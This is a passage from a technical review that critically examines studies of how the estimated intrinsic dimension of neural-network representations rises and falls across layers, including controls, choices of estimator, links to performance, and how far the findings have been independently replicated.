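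This experiment tests only the fall in estimated dimension. The network trained on correct labels had no initial rise either, so shuffling the labels could not remove one. The abstract of the 2019 paper correctly lists networks trained on random labels among those that lack the profile, but this overstates what the control shows, because the same network also lacks the rise when trained on correct labels.

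The two networks also differed in how much training they received. The network with correct labels was trained for 200 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.0004, without momentum. The network with shuffled labels was trained for 500 passes at a learning rate of 0.0005 with a momentum of 0.9, which makes each step up to ten times as effective. By this rough count, it received about thirty times as much training. Some difference was unavoidable because memorizing random labels takes longer, but training a network on correct labels for equally long would have shown whether the extra training matters. The contrast in intrinsic dimension is still large enough that the fall probably depends on labels the network can generalize from.

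### Shuffled text

Cheng and colleagues tested trained language models on shuffled text. They put all the tokens of each corpus in random order, then cut the result into 20-token snippets as before. This preserved word frequencies but removed grammar and meaning. In all five models, the estimated dimension stayed low through all the layers. They describe the peak as absent in one place and significantly reduced in another. The second description is safer, because they also mention small peaks on the shuffled text.

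This is the cleanest of the controls because the weights, widths and sample sizes were all identical. It also avoids a problem with the control of Lee and colleagues, who shuffled the words within each sentence and so changed which words could come last. Cheng and colleagues cut both kinds of text at arbitrary points, so their final tokens should be about equally varied.

They conclude that the peak depends on "meaningful linguistic processing". The experiment supports a less specific claim, that the peak depends on text the model can interpret. Shuffled text is unlike anything in the training data, and a model may bring less context into the last token when that context is useless for prediction. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between ordinary and shuffled sentences grows with sentence length, from 5 to 17 words, which is consistent with both explanations.

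### Early training checkpoints

Cheng and colleagues tracked intrinsic dimension across the layers of Pythia-6.9B using published checkpoints from its training. Over training, the estimates rose in all layers and the curve became more peaked. They call the starting point untrained, but the earliest checkpoint they list is step 512 of 143,000.

Step 512 is a poor substitute for random weights. Lee and colleagues used TwoNN to follow three sizes of Pythia through training, on both their artificial sentences and the Pile. In both cases, the estimates dropped sharply before about step 1,000 and then diverged across layers. Step 512 may therefore lie in or near a dip, in which case some of the later growth would be a recovery from it.

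The difference between ordinary and shuffled sentences also changes during training. Early on, shuffled sentences with more independent word choices had clearly higher estimates than those with fewer. Around step 1,000 this gap mostly disappeared, while the same gap for ordinary sentences settled at about 25 dimensions. Scores on language and reasoning tests began to rise at about the same time. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were starting to extract meaning. That may be right, but much else changes in a network this early in training, so the timing alone can't show what caused the change.

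Two recent studies suggest that most of the shape appears early in training. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that the TwoNN profile of an 8-billion-parameter model was already visible at an early checkpoint and persisted through training. In the 12-layer transformer of *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* (2026), the estimates rose rapidly early in training and then levelled off. By the end, they peaked at layer 8 and fell markedly after layer 10. Steady growth of the peak throughout training may therefore be specific to Pythia.

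### Whether different values of k explain the contrast

Cheng and colleagues chose the neighbourhood size k separately for each control by looking for a plateau, so k often differs between the curves they compare. For Llama on WikiText, they used k = 64 for ordinary text and k = 16 for shuffled text. On Bookcorpus, they used 32 for ordinary text and 128 for shuffled text. These comparisons therefore change k as well as the text.

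A larger neighbourhood size, k, tends to lower high estimates, so using a larger k for the shuffled text could exaggerate its contrast with ordinary text. But k was larger for the shuffled text in six of the 15 combinations of model and corpus, smaller in six and the same in three. OPT and Pythia had the same k for both kinds of text on Bookcorpus, and their peaks were still significantly higher on ordinary text, even though Bookcorpus had the lowest peaks of the three corpora.

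Lee and colleagues also found the collapse on shuffled sentences, both with TwoNN, whose neighbour ranks are fixed, and with the MLE. Their comparison has the problem with final words but uses a fixed scale. Cheng and colleagues' comparison avoids that problem but doesn't fix the scale, so two separate errors would be needed to produce the same result in both. The studies are not independent, however, as Emily Cheng is an author of both. The choice of k could change the size of the contrast but is very unlikely to have created it.

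The checkpoints are a less certain case because Cheng and colleagues used k = 4 at step 512 on the Pile and WikiText, but 32 or 64 later. The smaller k would normally raise the early estimates and so make the growth look smaller than it was.

Recurring words could have the opposite effect. With k = 4, GRIDE compares the distances to a snippet's 4th and 8th neighbours, and both neighbours can end in the same word as the snippet if at least nine snippets end in that word. With k = 32, this requires at least 65 snippets. In English, the word of rank r in frequency makes up very roughly 0.1/r of a text. In 10,000 snippets, the words from about rank 16 to rank 111 would therefore each end between 9 and 64 snippets, and together they would end about a fifth of all snippets. For that fifth, k = 4 could measure how one word varies with its context, which tends to give a low estimate, while k = 32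 would include other words.

The different k may have shifted the early curve up or down, and nobody has measured by how much. Plotting the Bookcorpus curves separately would settle much of the question, because k was 32 at every checkpoint for that corpus, but the published figure averages over the three corpora.

### Links to performance

If the estimates were mostly noise, they should not predict how well a network works. In image classifiers, the correlation of 0.94 between the last hidden layer's estimate and the error rate covers 14 networks, and among the five ResNets alone it was 0.99. (The error here is the top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among the network's five best guesses.)

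The correlation between estimated dimension and accuracy disappears when the architecture stays the same. Ansuini and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 fifty times from different random weights and found a correlation of −0.003. They point out that accuracy hardly varied between runs, which leaves little to predict. Doimo compared 895 ImageNet classes, with 1,300 pictures each, within a single ResNet-152. The estimates varied widely, from 13 to 29, but their correlation with per-class accuracy was very small.

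The strong correlation is therefore between architectures, which also differ in depth, in the width of the last hidden layer (512 to 4,096 units) and in many other ways. Better architectures tend to have lower estimates, but lower dimension may not be what makes them better. More importantly for the hump, this result is about the end of the network, where the estimate could be low with or without an earlier peak.

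Cheng and colleagues compared the peak in language models with surprisal, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The rank correlation between surprisal and the onset of the peak was 0.65 (p = 0.01), so better prediction went with an earlier onset. The correlation between surprisal and the height of the peak was −0.46 (p = 0.09), so better prediction also went with higher peaks, though less clearly.

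Both p-values are too low. They come from 15 points, five models measured on three corpora each, but a given model's peak begins at nearly the same layer on every corpus. There are therefore only about five different onsets, and three of the 15 points come from OPT, which peaks late. With five independent points, even a rank correlation of 0.9 has a p-value of 0.08, and only a perfect ordering would give one below 0.05.

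The result for peak height is weaker still. All the models had lower peaks on Bookcorpus, which Cheng and colleagues consider the least similar to the training data. If the models also predicted that corpus worst, differences between corpora could produce the negative correlation even if better models don't have higher peaks. Separately, peak height rose with model size from Pythia-2.8B to Pythia-12B, with most of the increase between the two smaller models. Larger Pythia models generally predict text better, so this also suggests that better models have higher peaks, but the comparison covers only three related models.

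Together, the correlations make pure noise an unlikely explanation. But they are poor evidence that intrinsic dimension explains the differences in performance, since stretching or vector length could also vary with model quality.

### What training could change besides dimension

The estimated dimension can rise without any learning, as it did for the koala photographs after contrast normalization. It would probably also rise in an otherwise random network with that normalization as its first layer. An image classifier may develop a similar operation during training, such as suppressing differences in brightness. This would produce the pattern Ansuini and colleagues observed, with a hump in the trained network and none in the untrained one, without any rise in the pointwise dimension in either network.

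The same is true of language models if, as Schulte and Rügamer suggest, the estimates rise because the model moves different prompts apart. A model with random weights has not learned to do this, and a trained model may do it less with shuffled text. The curve would then be lower in both cases, as it would if the hump were a change in dimension.

Measuring the suspected causes in the controls would do more to separate the explanations. Spectral entropy is the obvious one to measure, since Schulte and Rügamer matched it to the hump only in trained networks on ordinary data. Lee and colleagues' component count rose on shuffled sentences while TwoNN fell, but entropy need not follow that count. If entropy, like the estimated dimension, stayed low on Cheng and colleagues' shuffled snippets, the spread of variance would remain a good explanation of the hump. If entropy rose to a peak there while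 the estimated dimension stayed low, that explanation would be seriously weakened.

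## Which results have been replicated and which have not

The controls make it unlikely that the estimators alone produce the rise and fall, but a few closely connected researchers ran most of those controls. Other groups have since measured intrinsic dimension in more than thirty models. Most found an early rise, fewer found a clear fall, and one found a dip where a peak was expected. The differences seem to come mainly from which vectors each group included in its point clouds.

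### Protein and image transformers

Between the two landmark studies, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test on transformers in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*. They examined ESM-2, a family of models that fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and Image GPT (iGPT), which generates pictures. They represented each protein or picture by the average of its tokens and applied TwoNN to 25,299 proteins and 90,000 ImageNet pictures.

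In ESM-2, the estimated intrinsic dimension peaked in the first third of the network, then fell to a plateau between 5 and 7 that lasted for more than half of the layers. Near the output it rose again, towards its value at the input. The peak was about 20 in the model with 35 million parameters, 25 in the one with 650 million and 32 in the one with 3 billion, while the plateau hardly changed. The plateau roughly matches an earlier estimate of 6 to 12, made by comparing protein sequences directly, without a network.

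In iGPT, the estimated intrinsic dimension first peaked at about 25, 28 and 32 in the small, medium and large models, then fell to about 22 in all three by 40% of the depth. The medium and large models had a second, shallower peak near the output, but the small one did not. Doimo had already followed this double peak through training in the large model. With 90,000 pictures, the random error of TwoNN should be around 0.3%, far too small to create the double peak.

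Valeriani and colleagues recorded each token's vector just after the normalization at the start of a block, so the vectors had roughly equal lengths before averaging. One extremely long vector therefore cannot explain these profiles. The second peak in iGPT also cannot come from a normalization applied only at the end of the network or, since the average covers every token, from repeated last words. Both remain possible causes of the second peak in language models.

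Results from training checkpoints agree with the earlier controls. In the large iGPT model, intrinsic dimension was flat across layers before training. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the peak formed early in training, and most of the drop to the plateau came between steps 10,000 and 30,000 of 500,000.

Valeriani and colleagues also measured what share of a point's nearest neighbours were still its neighbours one layer later. In ESM-2, this share was about half in the first 40% of the layers and more than 90% on the plateau of the larger models. Multiplying all distances by the same factor would not change any neighbours, so the layers under the peak do more than rescale the data. But some of the change in neighbours follows from the high dimension itself. When the estimated dimension is 32, the second neighbour is typically only 3% farther away than the first, compared with about 18%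 when the estimate is 6, so a small change can swap them more easily.

### The residual stream and the updates to it

The broadest survey, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025), covers 28 models from the GPT-2, Llama, Mistral, Pythia and other families. For most of the models, they used multiple-choice questions from ten datasets of 872 to 7,600 questions each, and represented each question by the last token of the prompt. They estimated intrinsic dimension with the MLE (for every k from 12 to 24), TwoNN, and GRIDE (with the 20th and 40th neighbours).

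Joshi and colleagues measured both the update that each layer's feed-forward block computes and the residual stream after the model adds that update. All the estimators gave a hump in the updates, but the curves were smoother and more monotonic in the residual stream. Schulte and Rügamer measured the residual stream in their language models, so the hump in the updates does not replicate the rise and fall there.

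A hump in the dimension of the updates is also compatible with the theorem that a layer cannot add dimensions. Each update depends on the whole residual stream, not only on the previous update. One block could write a single varying number into the stream and the next could write ten, even if the stream contained all ten from the start.

Another difficulty is that the prompts all end with "Answer:". Models such as Llama do not add a position vector to each token, so the last token enters the first layer as the same vector for every question. Its dimension therefore has to rise, as with the summary token of a vision transformer, which makes the early rise less informative than in studies whose texts end in different words. However, the identical endings do rule out differences between last words as a cause of the hump.

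Joshi and colleagues followed Pythia's residual stream through training, using arithmetic problems. They describe a hump that emerges with training and, in the larger models, a low point, which they call a "reverse peak", just before the layers where accuracy starts to rise. The survey supports a hump in the updates across many models and three estimators, but its evidence for a hump in the residual stream is mixed.

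### Clouds with many tokens from each text

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) used every token position in randomly chosen Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 points per layer. In all six models, the estimates rose to a peak in the middle layers and fell towards the output. Mabrok calls this shape an "hourglass", although the curves are highest in the middle, where an hourglass is narrowest.

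| Model | Layers | TwoNN at the peak | MLE at the peak | MLE at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 12 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |

The peaks in the table exclude layer 0, the token vectors before any processing, because the MLE gave inflated values there. Mabrok attributes this to the nearly uniform spread of those vectors. Repeated words may also distort the estimate. In Pythia, every occurrence of a word starts as the same vector, so many neighbours are at a distance of zero, which neither formula can handle. Whether the MLE curve rises at the start therefore depends on whether layer 0 is included.

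Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found the opposite shape, with the estimate dipping in the middle layers. They gave language models 50 school mathematics problems and recorded the representation from which the model predicted each new token, for up to 30 tokens per problem. They then applied the MLE with k = 20 to the resulting points, at most 1,500 per layer. The dip appeared in Qwen3-8B, and they report the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a less distinct one in Gemma3-12B. They interpret the dip as a stage where the model turns details of the text into compact, abstract rules.

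The models cannot explain the dip, because two of them have the usual shape in other studies. Intrinsic dimension rises early in Llama-3.1-8B in Schulte and Rügamer's data, and it peaks in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B in the data of Osman and colleagues. The MLE is also an unlikely cause, since Mabrok found humps with it. The most obvious remaining difference is the point cloud.

Each answer contributes up to 30 points, and the estimator uses each point's 20 nearest neighbours. If the middle layers mostly represent the problem being solved, all 20 neighbours can come from the same answer, so the estimate describes variation within one short answer. In layers where the current or next word matters more, neighbours can come from other answers. Osman and colleagues found a similar switch with nouns, with low estimates while neighbours shared a noun. Such a switch could produce the dip without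 any loss of independent directions. Repeating the measurement with one token from each of 1,500 problems would test this.

### The studies side by side

The table lists the main studies that followed estimated dimension across layers. Unless it says otherwise, language-model clouds contain one last token per text.

| Study | Networks | Points in each cloud | Estimator and neighbours | Estimated dimension with depth |
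|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | 14 image classifiers | 450 images of one class | TwoNN | rises, peaks, falls |
| Recanatesi and colleagues | 2 image classifiers | images of one class | neighbour distances; graph with 20 neighbours | rises, peaks, falls |
| Doimo | ResNet-152 | 90,000 images | GRIDE, 2nd and 4th | rises, peaks, falls |
| *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation* | 4 image classifiers | 500 images of one class | TwoNN, MLE, Gride–Profiled | rises, peaks, falls |
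| Schulte and Rügamer | image classifiers | 500 images of one class | TwoNN | rises, peaks, falls |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | convolutional network | artificial strings | neighbour distance against sample size | falls throughout |
| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2, 3 sizes | 25,299 proteins, tokens averaged | TwoNN | peaks, falls to a plateau, rises |
| Valeriani and colleagues | iGPT, 3 sizes | 90,000 images, tokens averaged | TwoNN | one peak in the small model, two in the others |
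| Cheng and colleagues | 5 language models | 10,000 snippets | GRIDE, often 32nd and 64th | peaks, falls, peaks again |
| Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello | 6 language and 3 speech models | 10,000 texts or clips | GRIDE, k from 1 to 128 | peaks at varying depths |
| Schulte and Rügamer | 3 language models | 10,000 prompts | GRIDE, six pairs up to 32nd and 64th | rises early, falls slightly |
| Osman and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 10,000 passages | GRIDE, farther neighbour 16th to 512th | central peak, sometimes a second |
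| Domenichelli and colleagues | 3 language models | 2,000 excerpts, compared with 15,000 | MLE, ESS and FCI, 1,000 neighbours | rises; the fall depends on the estimator |
| Joshi and colleagues | 28 language models | 872 to 7,600 questions | MLE, 12 to 24; TwoNN; GRIDE, 20th and 40th | hump in the updates, smoother in the residual stream |
| Mabrok | 6 language models | 1,800 tokens, all positions | TwoNN, MLE | rises after layer 0, peaks, falls |
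| Zhang and colleagues | 5 language models | up to 1,500 generated tokens | MLE, 20 | dips in the middle |

### How independent the studies are

Many of these studies share authors. Alessandro Laio co-authored both landmark studies, the papers that introduced TwoNN and GRIDE, and the work on proteins and iGPT. Diego Doimo co-authored all of these except the TwoNN paper and the 2019 study. Iuri Macocco worked on the 2024 landmark study and on the papers by Osman and Domenichelli. Emily Cheng led the 2024 study and the later one on speech. Laio, Doimo and Macocco also helped develop DADApy, a software package that Valeriani and colleagues used for TwoNN.

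These researchers have also criticized their own results. Marco Baroni and Macocco, co-authors of the 2024 study, later helped show that one kind of peak near the output comes from neighbours that stop sharing a word. But connected researchers tend to reuse choices, such as using the last token or 10,000 texts, so a problem with one choice can appear in every paper.

The most convincing outside replication comes from Schulte and Rügamer, who had no reason to favour the hump because they reject its usual interpretation. They reproduced the early rise in Pythia-6.9B and in newer versions of the Llama and Mistral models. They averaged six GRIDE scales instead of choosing k from a plateau, so the rise does not depend on that choice. However, they used DADApy and deliberately followed the design of Cheng and colleagues, including its use of the last token and one of its text collections.

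Their work on convolutional networks is closer to a rerun. They used the same image categories and estimator as Ansuini and colleagues, and they label the main plot as adapted from the 2019 paper. A rerun can reveal a coding error but not a bias in the images or the estimator. Their test of vision transformers is new. It also showed an early rise, but the dimension of the summary token has to rise in any case.

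TwoNN, the MLE and GRIDE share most of their assumptions, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than it would be if their assumptions differed. Shared software is a smaller concern, because TwoNN is a short formula that is easy to program. The graph method of Recanatesi and colleagues and the angle-based estimators of Domenichelli and colleagues are more independent checks, but each comes from a single study.

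### Which parts of the profile recur

The next table counts all studies connected to Laio, Doimo, Macocco or Emily Cheng as one group. The counts are minimums and leave out the developers of Gride–Profiled.

| Claim | Groups | Estimators | Networks | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate rises early | 5, one of them mainly in the updates | TwoNN, MLE, GRIDE, graph, ESS, FCI | image classifiers; image, protein and language transformers | small digit network; artificial strings; generated answers |
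| It falls late in image classifiers | 3 | TwoNN, GRIDE, graph | convolutional networks | 2 of 4 networks with Gride–Full |
| It falls late in language models | 4, one of them mainly in the updates | TwoNN, MLE, GRIDE, ESS | most models tested | Qwen2.5 with FCI; generated answers |
| There is only one peak | 4, one of them mainly in the updates | TwoNN, MLE, graph | image classifiers; small iGPT; some language models | larger iGPT models; the 5 models of Cheng and colleagues |
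| There is a second peak near the output | 1 | TwoNN, GRIDE | 2 iGPT models; 6 language models | small iGPT; image classifiers |
| Networks with a lower final estimate are more accurate | 1 | TwoNN | image classifiers | many language tasks |

The early rise is the best-replicated result. The fall is almost as well replicated in image classifiers, but its size varies widely in language models. Schulte and Rügamer describe a slight decrease, whereas the MLE falls by 36% to 53% from the peak to the final layer in Mabrok's six models. If Mabrok recorded the final layer after the last normalization, the normalization could account for part of that drop.

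No outside group in the table has reported the second peak. It may be a general feature of larger models, or it may result from how the one circle of researchers that reported it builds its point clouds, although the iGPT and language-model clouds differ a lot.

The peak occurs at different depths in different models. It lies in the first 20% to 40% of the layers in the VGG and ResNet classifiers, and ESM-2 and iGPT also have an early first peak. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello found peaks at 25% to 50% of depth in three Pythia models, about 63% to 75% in OPT models, and 75% to 94% in speech models. Joshi and colleagues report that larger models tend to peak earlier, but the smallest of the three Pythia models peaked earliest. The two results come from different texts, and Joshi and colleagues' result concerns the updates.

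The height of the peak is even less reproducible, because different estimators give values that differ severalfold for the same layer. Its relation to model size is also uncertain. The peak grew with size in ESM-2, iGPT and the Pythia models of Cheng and colleagues. In Mabrok's data, the TwoNN peak is only 0.4 higher for Pythia-1B than for Pythia-160M, although Pythia-1B has six times as many parameters. A large difference would probably have shown up despite the small sample, since TwoNN still separated cubes of dimension 17 and 24 in the earlier test with 2,500 points.

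The estimated intrinsic dimension at the last layer also seems to depend on the task. It ended well below its input value in AlexNet, but returned to about that value in ESM-2 and iGPT. Valeriani and colleagues attribute the return to reconstruction, since a model that has to produce particular amino acids or pixels needs the details again at the end. A classifier can discard everything except the class. This explanation is plausible, but they did not train the same network on both kinds of task.

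The link between a low final estimate and good performance has carried over to language models only on some tasks. Joshi and colleagues compared the estimate for the last layer's update with accuracy in Llama models, and the rank correlation ranged from −0.94 on one set of film reviews to −0.14 on social science questions. When they included all models that did better than guessing, it ranged from −0.80 to 0.05. They say the correlation disappears in this larger comparison, but it stayed at −0.66 or stronger on three of the nine tasks.

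### Whether meaning is clearest at the peak or in the valley

Cheng et al. and Valeriani et al. draw opposite practical lessons from the hump. Cheng et al. found that probes for grammatical and semantic well-formedness in language models came close to their best accuracy around the peak. Valeriani et al. found the most meaningful representations in ESM-2 and iGPT after the first peak, on the plateau or in the valley. They therefore recommend using the low point of the curve to choose a layer when there is no labelled data.

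They measured meaning by the fraction of a point's nearest neighbours that have the same label. The label was the ImageNet class for images and the superfamily, a group of distantly related proteins, for proteins. The protein test covered 10,256 proteins from 288 superfamilies. They also note that iGPT's minimum of about 22 is close to the final estimates for image classifiers trained on ImageNet. This is weak support, because the samples differed greatly in size and two sets of points can have the same dimension but contain different information.

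The two tests can disagree even within one network. Suppose the points in each of two classes vary in 100 independent directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the class centres lie 2 units apart along one of them. A probe that uses this direction classifies 84% of points correctly. But the average squared distance is 200 between points of the same class and 204 between points of different classes, so class has little effect on which points are near each other.

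If a later layer removes 95 of the other directions, the probe is still right 84% of the time, but the average squared distances are now 10 within a class and 14 between classes, so neighbours are more likely to share a class. The dimension has fallen from 100 to 5, but the layer has added no information about the classes. A probe can therefore do well at the layer where dimension peaks, even though neighbours match best at a later layer where dimension is low.

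The difference between the tests may account for much of the disagreement, but the studies also used different models, data and ways of representing an input. Cheng and colleagues found a probe result at the peak and Valeriani and colleagues found a neighbour result after it, so neither directly contradicts the other. Applying both tests to the same layers of one model would separate the effect of the test from that of the model.

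Two other studies tentatively support the valley, though neither is a clean comparison. Joshi and colleagues converted each layer's residual stream directly into an answer. On the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark, accuracy always rose most sharply after the peak in estimated dimension. However, they measured that peak in the updates to the residual stream, not in the stream itself, so the two curves describe different vectors.

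Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize patterns such as ABBA in four-word sequences like "cat dog dog cat", then tested them on sequences of words not used in training. The classifiers did best in the middle layers, where the estimated dimension was low. But each vocabulary supplied only 120 sequences, and the classifiers used updates to the residual stream, whereas the dimension was estimated from the residual stream itself, on answers to mathematics problems. The overlap in depth suggests, but does not show, that the same representations were both low-dimensional and abstract.
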